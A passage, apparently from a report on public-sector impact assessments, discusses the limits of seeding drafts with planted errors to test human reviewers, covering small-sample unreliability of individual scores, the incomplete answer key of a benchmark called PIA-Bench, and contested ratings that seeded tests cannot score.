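Reviewers feel the most pressure to object for show when managers score them individually, and small tests are too unreliable for such scores. If eight reviewers share the 40 seeded drafts, each gets five. A reviewer with the average catch rate of 25% has a 24% chance of missing the errors in all five, so the agency could easily discipline someone for bad luck. It would do better to use the results to judge the process, for example by comparing the catch rate before and after it gives reviewers more time.

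Finally, planted errors cannot test reviewers on questions that have no agreed answer. Two careful people may disagree about whether a ten-minute delay for recruiters is a material harm, or whether the harm to carers is "high" or "very high". PIA-Bench had a related difficulty because the agencies' own documents, which it used as an answer key, were incomplete. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend judging open-ended work by its outcomes, which for the city means the slower comparison with what happened to applicants.

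In seeded tests, the city could plant only omissions that a panel, including people from the affected group, had agreed were serious. The catch rate would then cover only clear cases. For contested ratings, the city can check whether the officers rated separately and gave reasons, but it cannot score whether they were right.
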